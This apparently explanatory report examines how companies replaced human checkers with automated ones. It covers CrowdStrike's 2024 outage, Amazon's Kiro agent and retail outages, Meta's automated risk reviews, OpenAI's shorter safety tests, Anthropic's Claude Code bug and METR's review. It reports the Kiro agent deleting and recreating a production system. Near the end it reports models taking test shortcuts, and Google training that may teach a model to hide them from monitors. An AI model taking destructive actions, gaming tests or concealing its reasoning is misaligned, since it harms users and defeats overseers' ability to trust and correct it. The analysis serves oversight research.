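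After the accident, Boeing searched its system and found 62 occasions since 2018 on which workers had opened or removed such plugs, all with the proper paperwork. This count is also misleading, because a search of the records can't find an opening that nobody recorded. The NTSB observed that the lack of a record for this aircraft was discovered only when investigators examined the plug's history.

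Boeing has since added inspections at nine critical points in production. Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, also designed devices that hold the plug in place even if the bolts are missing. Workers can't fit the cabin wall panel unless the devices are engaged, and the bolts hang on cords so that anyone can see when they are out. Like the connectors that electricians can't join wrongly, this design doesn't depend on an inspector noticing a mistake. Boeing expected to start building it into new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

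## Software outages at CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. An automated check had passed the file. CrowdStrike later explained in detail how its checks had failed, but nobody has established that it had cut the people who might have caught the fault. Amazon had cut about 30,000 jobs, but it has disclosed little about what went wrong in its outages of 2025 and 2026.

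### How the faulty file passed

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the core of the operating system, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on a new version of the program, then releases it to its own staff and then to early adopters. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files called Rapid Response Content, which list patterns of suspicious behaviour, did not go through these stages. CrowdStrike considered them configuration data rather than code, and a program called the Content Validator checked each one before release.

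In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of file to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this file type was defined with 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st criterion in a file was a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon did not have to look up the 21st value.

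| 2024 | Test or release | 21st criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | 12 automated test cases | Wildcard | Passed |
| 5 March | Stress test | Matched any value | Passed |
| 5 March to 24 April | Four releases to customers | Wildcard | Worked as expected |
| 19 July | Validator's check of the new file | Specific | Passed |
| 19 July | Release to customers | Specific | Windows crashed |

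The validator compared the July file with the definition, found 21 criteria for 21 inputs, and passed it. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

The validator used the definition as its test oracle, but the definition did not match the program, so repeating the check would not have revealed the error. AI played no part in this failure, since the validator was a conventional program that applied fixed rules. However, AI-written tests can fail in a similar way when they take their expected results from faulty code.

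### CrowdStrike's reasons for trusting the file

CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the file: the tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier files of the same type that had worked. None of these could have revealed the fault, because the tests and the earlier releases all used a wildcard in the 21st position, and the validator relied on the wrong number of inputs.

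Four successes would have been weak evidence even if the earlier files had been typical. If a type of file fails with probability *p*, four in a row succeed with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. That is 5% when *p* is about 0.53, so four successes can't rule out a failure rate of one half at the usual 95% level. CrowdStrike had presumably released many files of other types without trouble, which would be a better reason to trust the validator in general. But neither of its reports gives the validator's recall.

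The release resembles an omission error by a whole organisation, because CrowdStrike treated the lack of a warning as evidence that the file was safe. But CrowdStrike designed these files to counter new attacks quickly, and each day of testing delays that protection, so its managers may have knowingly accepted some risk rather than trusted the validator too much.

Loading the file onto a few ordinary computers would probably have exposed the fault quickly, because the crash came as soon as Windows next notified Falcon of the relevant kind of activity. A staged release would also have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8 million affected computers and stopped when they crashed, only about 80,000 would have crashed.

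More testers would not necessarily have helped. Both people and programs tested the new type of file, and people chose the test data with the wildcard in it. The company needed either someone to ask what would happen if the 21st criterion were specific, or a rule that every field must be tested with a specific criterion. Neither of CrowdStrike's reports discusses staffing.

Most of the changes CrowdStrike made after the outage would work however much anyone trusts the validator. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific criterion, and tests every new file rather than only the first of each type. It corrected the number of inputs and added a check that compares the two counts when it builds Falcon. Falcon now checks the length of the list before reading from it, so a similar mismatch should no longer crash the computer. New files go to a small group of machines first and then to others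 in stages, and customers can decide when to accept them. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code and began an independent review of its quality process.

### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

Amazon's first disputed outage happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. The *Financial Times* reported it in February 2026, and in March the newspaper reported a series of outages at Amazon's online shop. Amazon published a rebuttal to each report.

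| | *Financial Times*, from employees and internal documents | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, December: cause | Engineers let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated a system | An engineer's account had broader permissions than expected |
| AWS, December: extent | 13 hours | One service, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Retail outages: role of AI | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a "trend of incidents" over several months | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
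| Retail outages: response | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior's approval for AI-assisted changes | No new approval rule for engineers who use AI tools |

The AWS service was Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that this could have happened with any tool or without one. It didn't say whether Kiro had deleted anything, and it called the interruption brief without giving a duration.

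Both explanations can be true. The permissions made the deletion possible and, if the employees are right, Kiro's decision caused it. Amazon is correct that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen to do so.

An AWS spokesperson told *The Stack* that Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action, unless a user changes that setting. If the engineer approved the deletion without checking it, this was probably a commission error. If someone had turned the requests off, nobody was checking at all. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off, but Amazon has not said whether they were.

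The two sides also disagree about a second event. The *Financial Times* said that AWS had suffered another outage involving AI, and Amazon called this "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

Amazon said the December event was minor, but responded by requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a colleague or whether the rule also covers AI agents.

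### The retail outages of March 2026

The outages at Amazon's shop were much larger. AllMind's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which summarises a Business Insider report on internal documents, reports losses of nearly 120,000 orders on 2 March and about 6.3 million on 5 March, when North American orders fell by 99%. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon attributed an outage that month to "a software code deployment".

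Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the *Financial Times* on the briefing note, which listed "novel GenAI usage" for which safeguards were not yet fully established as a contributing factor. The note also contained the rule about senior approval, which came from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been trying to hide an embarrassing cause or correct an error.

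Amazon said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first claims, and that the outages under review had separate causes. The outages Amazon described all took place within about a week, but the briefing note concerned a trend that went back to the third quarter of 2025. AI tools could therefore have played a part in only one recent incident, as Amazon said, even if the note is accurate about the earlier months. Outsiders can't check either claim because Amazon has not published a list of the incidents.

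In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's account is right and contrary evidence was available, this was a commission error. Amazon doesn't say what evidence the engineer had, but the engineer could presumably have inspected the current state of the system. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's date or its references to retired systems, which an AI tool's summary can leave out.

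Amazon's statement that no AI-written code was involved therefore addresses the concern that AI writes bad code, but not the risk that people rely too much on AI when they write the code or enter the commands themselves. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's error have "broader impact than it should have". Limiting how far one change can spread would help whether the bad idea came from an AI tool, a wiki or the engineer.

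The dispute about approvals is harder to resolve. Treadwell's note may have described a plan that Amazon dropped, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* says Amazon introduced the senior reviews, which Amazon denies. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a separate, temporary programme for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV, citing Business Insider, says engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them. This would be consistent with Amazon's denial if the rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

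The internal reviews that AllMind summarises also found that people had bypassed existing controls. At Boeing, a required inspection of the door plug never happened because nobody had created the record that would trigger it. Similarly, requiring a second reviewer does little unless the system blocks any release without one.

### Job cuts and pressure to use AI

Roytburg reports that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people. After the October cuts, he said the reason was culture, while a company memo cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology". A longtime employee told the *Financial Times* that the workload was growing and "it just feels untenable", according to PC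 Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*.

The trend in the briefing note began before the October cuts, so the cuts can't have started it, though they may have made it worse. This timing counts against the simple explanation that Amazon had outages because it replaced its checkers with AI. Amazon also hasn't said how many of the 30,000 people tested software, reviewed code or ran the systems that failed.

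To estimate the effect of the cuts, someone would need to know how many changes each team released, how many caused outages, and how many reviewers the team lost. If engineers released twice as many changes and the same share of them failed, outages would double even if the teams lost no staff and were just as careful. Comparing teams that lost many reviewers with teams that lost few, before and after the cuts, could help separate the effect of losing reviewers from the effect of releasing more changes. Amazon may have the data, but it hasn't published such an analysis.

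The evidence that pressure to use AI caused the outages is also indirect. Orosz argues that companies such as Amazon reward engineers for using AI agents as much as possible, which "naturally leads to overuse". He also suggests that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much. Both explanations are plausible, but they are his interpretations of the *Financial Times*'s reporting. The wiki incident shows that at least one engineer relied on a wrong answer, but not whether that engineer felt any pressure to use the tool.

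### Amazon since March

The 90-day programme should have ended in about June 2026, but there seems to be no public account of its results. Amazon has kept expanding its use of AI. In August, Rijo (2026) reported that more than 1,500 employees had joined an internal contest to build things with AI (*Amazon HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code after cutting 30,000 jobs*).

In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers to focus on results rather than AI use. The accompanying memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", mainly because they are disconnected from what matters, and adds that using them as targets could do harm. This warning matters for code review because an engineer who wants to complete more reviews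 can read less of each change.

The same memo urges engineers to adopt AI as soon as possible and says that, for now, the flawed measures correlate well with results. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, notes that the memo tells engineers to report work that AI doesn't help with, but also recommends watching the tenth of teams or people who use AI least. He points out that an engineer who reports that a tool failed could end up in that group. If engineers don't report these failures, managers will think the tools work better than they do.

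Some Amazon teams now produce software very quickly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) describes an AWS team that took an AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. According to *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026), thousands of AI agents wrote every line of a new AWS product. Amazon is also working on better automated checks, and in December it announced Project C2, which combines AI with mathematical logic to find rare bugs in open-source software. Brooker (2026) says in *Project C2* that the tool catches bugs the most advanced AI models miss. If so, it could be more useful as a second check than another AI model, because models tend to miss the same bugs.

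### Can senior engineers keep up?

Organisations disagree about whether people should review AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* notes that Debian, which produces a version of Linux, requires human review of every change, whereas the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code. Approval by a senior engineer is a compromise. Senior engineers are a sensible choice of reviewer because, in the survey of developers in Bangladesh, those with more experience were much more likely to read AI-written code thoroughly, but their time is limited.

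The average time available for each change is

(number of reviewers × review time per person) ÷ number of changes

Suppose a company has ten senior engineers who each spend eight hours a week on code review, within the six to ten hours that the median developer reported in the *Level Up!* survey. If they review 160 changes a week, they can spend 30 minutes on each change. If the company then loses two engineers and AI tools raise the number of changes to 240, the other eight can spend only 16 minutes on each. If changes also become 50% longer, they have less than 11 minutes for the amount of code that used to get 30. To restore the old level of attention, each of them would have to spend more than 22 hours a week on review.

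The best evidence that AI shifts work onto experienced people comes from an early coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's open-source projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with those in other languages, before and after Copilot's preview release in June 2021. The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more changes, and changes needed 2.4% more rework. Core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer contributions. The comparison group makes it more likely that Copilot caused the difference. Copilot in 2021 only suggested code as people typed, so today's agents may have a much larger effect.

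More recent figures suggest that they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research, with between 54,000 and 162,000 completed changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. If the number of reviewers and their hours stayed the same, each line would get about 35% of the attention it used to. Reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI use. This could mean that they read less carefully, or that the code had fewer problems worth mentioning.

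The same study found that people reviewed changes less often when they showed signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for the gap, in which case most people who use AI have their changes reviewed about as often as those who don't.

Vendors report larger figures. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more changes, the average change was 154% larger, and reviews took 91% longer. Multiplying the first two figures gives about five times as much code, yet these teams finished only 21% more tasks. Either much of the extra code achieved little or the averages are misleading, perhaps because of a few very large changes.

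AI has not clearly made code review faster. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent users said AI had not reduced the time they spent on it. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Developers in *Level Up!* described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. The paper also cites a mid-sized company that told staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review also doubled, and AI reviews largely replaced human ones.

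Many changes already go through with little sign that a person looked at them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent-written changes in the projects it studied had a recorded review, and that people took part in 42% of those reviews. Multiplying the two gives

0.711 × 0.424 ≈ 0.30

so only about 30% of agent-written changes had a recorded human review. The true share is probably higher, because people can read a change without leaving a comment. On the other hand, about a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, and someone who gives an instruction has not necessarily checked the code.

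However, among open-source projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Project owners may have learned from bad experiences, or the early adopters may have been unusually careless. The measure also counts a ten-second glance as a review, so each line could still be getting less attention.

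Senior approval would probably work best for a few risky changes, with enough time to review each. Amazon's reported reviews for 335 critical systems are closer to this than a rule covering every AI-assisted change. Requiring a signature may add little by itself, since making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change how they used automation. Even a careful senior engineer would probably have approved CrowdStrike's file unless they had compared the definition with Falcon's code.

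Judging which changes are risky is also difficult. *3100 Opinions* found that, among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Test changes can be risky, even if they seem safe because customers never run the tests. AI-written tests often treat a faulty result as correct, and a senior engineer who approves a later change because all the tests pass may be relying on tests that nobody has read.

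## Release checks at Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Amazon has not said how many of the people it laid off did any checking. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has been more open. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs from the teams that look for risks in its products, and the executive in charge told staff that automation had reduced the need for them. This is the clearest case of a company cutting testing staff after automating their work. It is much weaker evidence on whether such cuts are safe, because there seem to be no public figures on how many risks Meta's reviews caught before or after the cuts.

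### How people reviewed Meta's products

For years, teams of reviewers checked whether Meta's new features could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or spread misleading or toxic content, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). People did almost all of this work, known inside Meta as privacy and integrity review, and product teams could not release an update until the reviewers approved it.

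Meta also had a legal duty to review privacy risks. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accepted a 20-year order. According to the FTC (2019), the company must review each new or changed product, service or practice for privacy risks before introducing it, and record its decisions. An independent assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years, and must do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on what managers say.

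As summarised by the FTC, the order does not require a person to carry out each review, so automating the reviews would not obviously break it. But the order also requires a programme that protects users' privacy, and a programme whose automated reviews let serious risks through might not meet that requirement.

The programme also had problems when people did most of the work. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause* (2023) quotes the assessor's first report, covering October 2020 to April 2021, which found that the main elements were in place but that Meta still had to do "substantial additional work". The FTC redacted the findings on privacy review in the public version, so outsiders can't use them as a baseline for judging the automated system.

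Based on that report and other allegations, the FTC proposed in May 2023 to bar Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps. Meta replied in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that it had since worked hard on the assessor's findings and was adding automation to manual processes. Meta and the FTC have also disputed who has authority over the settlement. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court, not the FTC, has that authority.

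### The questionnaire and the "instant decision"

In May 2025 NPR obtained internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team can launch once it confirms that it has met these requirements. People no longer review every project by default, but they still review some, such as those that involve new risks or where the team asks for more feedback.

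Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and a system applies them. He added that anything the system flags or the rules do not cover goes to a person.

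These accounts can be reconciled. If nine in ten changes are routine, a company that automates only low-risk decisions will still automate 90% of its decisions. And a system that applies written rules is an automated check whether or not anyone calls it AI. The disagreement is about what counts as low risk. The documents show that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman confirmed that the new process would cover youth protection from the start. Some changes to a children's product are surely trivial, but a person or an automated system still has to identify them.

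The questionnaire looks like the weakest part of the process because the people who answer it built the product, and even an honest, careful team can report only the risks it has noticed. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

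A fault in Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children under 13, illustrates this. The app was supposed to let children talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The *Order to Show Cause* alleges that from June 2018 to July 2019, a child using an Android device could start a group chat with several approved contacts without the app checking whether those contacts were approved to talk to each other. If a questionnaire had asked the developers whether children could talk only to approved contacts, they would presumably have said yes, since they had designed the app to work that way.

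A human reviewer reading the same answer might also have believed it, though an experienced one might have asked what happens in a group. A tool that examined the code instead of the developers' answers might have done better than the questionnaire or the reviewer, and Meta now says it has such tools. Meta also says that it found the coding errors itself, fixed them quickly and told the FTC, and that no company can prevent every bug.

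### Auditing afterwards

Meta's main safeguard for the automated decisions is to audit them later. The protection this gives depends on how many decisions people audit and how quickly. Meta's *Privacy progress update* says the company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month. If 90% of these get an automated decision, that is 1,620 automated decisions a month.

Suppose the system wrongly passes 1% of them, or about 16 a month, and auditors examine a random 100. On average they will find one mistake, and the chance that they find none at all is

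0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or more than one in three. The other 15 mistakes stay in the products. Boeing's audit of its mechanics had the same limitation. Auditing every decision would find many more mistakes, but it would need a large staff of reviewers, which is what Meta was reducing.

Under the old process, a reviewer could stop a harmful feature before anyone used it, whereas an audit after launch can only stop the harm from continuing. Some privacy harms are hard to undo, since Meta can't make outsiders forget data they have already seen.

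### The cuts of October 2025

The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) relays a *New York Times* report on the layoffs. Most of those laid off had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. AI would then review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review products with high or novel risks.

Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy and compliance officer for products, told staff in a memo that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to an automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes another line of the memo, which *Business Insider* obtained: "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did." According to People Matters, Protti called the change a "natural next step" and said human judgement would remain critical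 for novel and complex issues.

Protti justified cutting testing staff by citing the performance of an automated check, which neither Uber nor CrowdStrike did. Whether he trusted the check too much depends on the evidence that it was "more accurate", and the parts of the memo that the press has published give none. He also used the word "consistent", but a system can be consistent without being accurate if it applies the same wrong rule to every product.

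Managers may also have had other reasons. The Week says executives were reportedly frustrated with the risk teams for slowing down products. Radical Compliance notes that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s, and that Protti wrote of automation, not specifically of AI. A company that outgrew chaotic manual procedures might well need fewer people, however much it trusted its software. The reports also do not say how many risk reviewers Meta had before the cut, so its relative size is unclear.

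### Meta's account in 2026, and the missing data

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) describes a broader system in which AI fills in forms in advance, points out legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on them. Protti writes that "in most cases" AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy, and that the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

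Engineers can fix a problem more easily if it is found while they are still writing the code. It is less clear how much protection the double-checking gives. If experts check most of the AI's decisions before launch, Meta has restored much of the protection it seemed to have removed in 2025. But the experts would see the AI's decision, and perhaps a form it had filled in, before forming their own view, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that they would miss many of the risks it overlooked. If the double-checking means the audits Meta described earlier, it comes too late to stop a launch. Either kind of check takes time to do well, and Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year.

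Protti writes that the programme delivers "dramatically better outcomes", but he gives no figures, such as how many risks the AI missed, how often the experts overruled it, or how many privacy incidents occurred before and after the change. Meta may have this information, and it could also plant known risks in test questionnaires to measure what share of them the system catches.

The FTC's order should also produce some evidence, because Meta must report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it. The number of such incidents per thousand launches, before and after the spring of 2025, would be a rough measure of escaped defects. It would miss privacy risks that do not involve a breach, and it would fall if Meta became worse at discovering incidents. The independent assessor's reports would be more informative, since the assessor tests the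 programme itself. Outsiders have neither the incident counts nor the assessor's reports, so they cannot tell whether Meta's products have become riskier.

Meta has also moved work from people to AI in content moderation, where it decides which posts break its rules. Meta says that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees told *The Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff.

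Both could be right, because an average can improve while one part gets much worse. In an invented example, people make 1,000 decisions, 200 of them about posts in other languages, and get 10% wrong in every language, which is 100 mistakes in total and 20 in other languages. An AI that makes 87 mistakes on the same decisions makes 13% fewer overall, but if 40 of them are in other languages, that is twice as many as people made there. An automated risk review could have the same problem if it handled routine launches better than people did and unusual ones worse.

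The evidence that Meta's managers overestimated AI is stronger in another part of the company. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents delivered less than expected. That plan involved AI doing the work, not only checking it. Meta also corrected the mistake, which was probably easier because an agent's failure to finish a job is more noticeable than a reviewer's failure to spot a risk.

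### OpenAI's shorter tests

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety-testing an AI model from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). These tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this "reckless".

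According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter and also said that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to testing. OpenAI answered that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly through automated tests. When the AI newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks.

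OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for automated tests, since a computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, and spreading them over six months would reveal nothing more. But specialists also test models by trying out ideas that nobody has scripted, and they can't do this 26 times as fast. If the old programme took 26 weeks and automated tests finish instantly, those tests would have to replace 25 weeks of the work, or 96% of it, for the rest to fit into one week. Otherwise, OpenAI must have assigned more people to the remaining work, which its critics deny, or done less of it.

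The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change. A new model that resembles its predecessor may need less testing, because testers already know what to look for. That argument is weaker if the new model has abilities that earlier ones lacked, since the tests are meant to find such abilities.

Calendar time is therefore a poor measure of how well OpenAI checked its models. A better measure would compare the shares of known dangerous abilities that the short and long tests found. OpenAI could have measured this by running the short tests on a model that testers had already examined for months. The newspaper's sources thought the tests were too short and OpenAI replied that they were good enough, but neither seems to have offered such a comparison.

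People still made the release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. But the group can only weigh the evidence it receives, so if an automated test misses a dangerous ability, reviewers at several levels may all miss it too.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training the most advanced models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational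 north star" and acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its public release. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely while staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

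These reviews address part of the 2025 criticism because a product team can't skip them just because it is in a hurry. They also take place before release, unlike Meta's audits of low-risk updates. A required review guarantees that someone makes a decision, but the people making it may have a week or six months to do so.

### Faults that got past every check at Anthropic

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had complained for weeks that it was getting worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

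In early March, Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering, to save users time, but many users disliked the trade-off. Later that month, engineers changed the program to delete Claude's old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour away. The program should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. In April, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to be brief, which made the code it wrote worse.

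The bug in the second change is an escaped defect. It got past several human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts and of the whole program, further automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and unrelated internal experiments hid it from staff who might have noticed it. After users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

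The five checks were probably not independent, because this fault arose from the way several systems worked together in a situation that few testers would think to create. Another check of the same kind would probably have done little to catch it. By contrast, five independent checks that each missed 30% of faults would together miss only about one fault in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024).

Anthropic later reran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This fits the CRBugBench result that agents do worse when finding a bug requires reading other files. The test covered only one bug, which engineers already knew about, so it doesn't show how many other bugs the newer model would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

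Weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm from the instruction to be brief. When Anthropic ran a wider set of tests after the complaints, one showed a 3% drop in performance. The original tests had measured the wrong things, a problem similar to that of CrowdStrike's tests, which had all used a wildcard. Anthropic promised to test such instructions more broadly, introduce risky changes gradually, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

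Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had cut testing staff or that reviewers trusted the automated checks too much. Human reviewers and automated checks both missed the bug, and users found it. A company without human reviewers would also have released it, so the case is not evidence for or against keeping them. It does show that when a bug passes every check, a company depends on listening to user complaints to find it. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones.

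### Judging whether a model is safe

A claim that a model is safe is harder to check than code because it has no test oracle. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined part of one in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

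METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

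A model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whether its safeguards are excellent or useless. A good record with such a model is therefore not evidence that the checks work, and it stops being reassuring as models improve. METR could see this partly because it was an outside reviewer with access to material the public lacked.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI on a skill related to this kind of review. They gave language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

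Since guessing would give 50% on average, the best model was only slightly better than a coin, and perhaps not even that. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a guesser is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

so guessing would produce a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best score is at the edge of that range, and the best of several models has had several chances to be lucky. The human estimate of 77% also shows that experts often disagree, so even an ideal judge might not score close to 100%.

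Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one below it. A score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck on so few pairs, but the rerun gives no sign that progress in other areas has carried over to choosing between research proposals. That task differs from deciding whether to release a model, but both require judging arguments that nobody can check against a correct answer. A developer whose AI reviewer finds most bugs in code therefore has little reason to expect it to find the flaws in a safety case.

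### How Google's training hid shortcuts

Google had a different problem, because checking changed what there was to see. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another program do so, to see whether a model is taking shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

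In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. This penalized the model for writing about a shortcut, so training could teach it either to take fewer shortcuts or to stop mentioning them.

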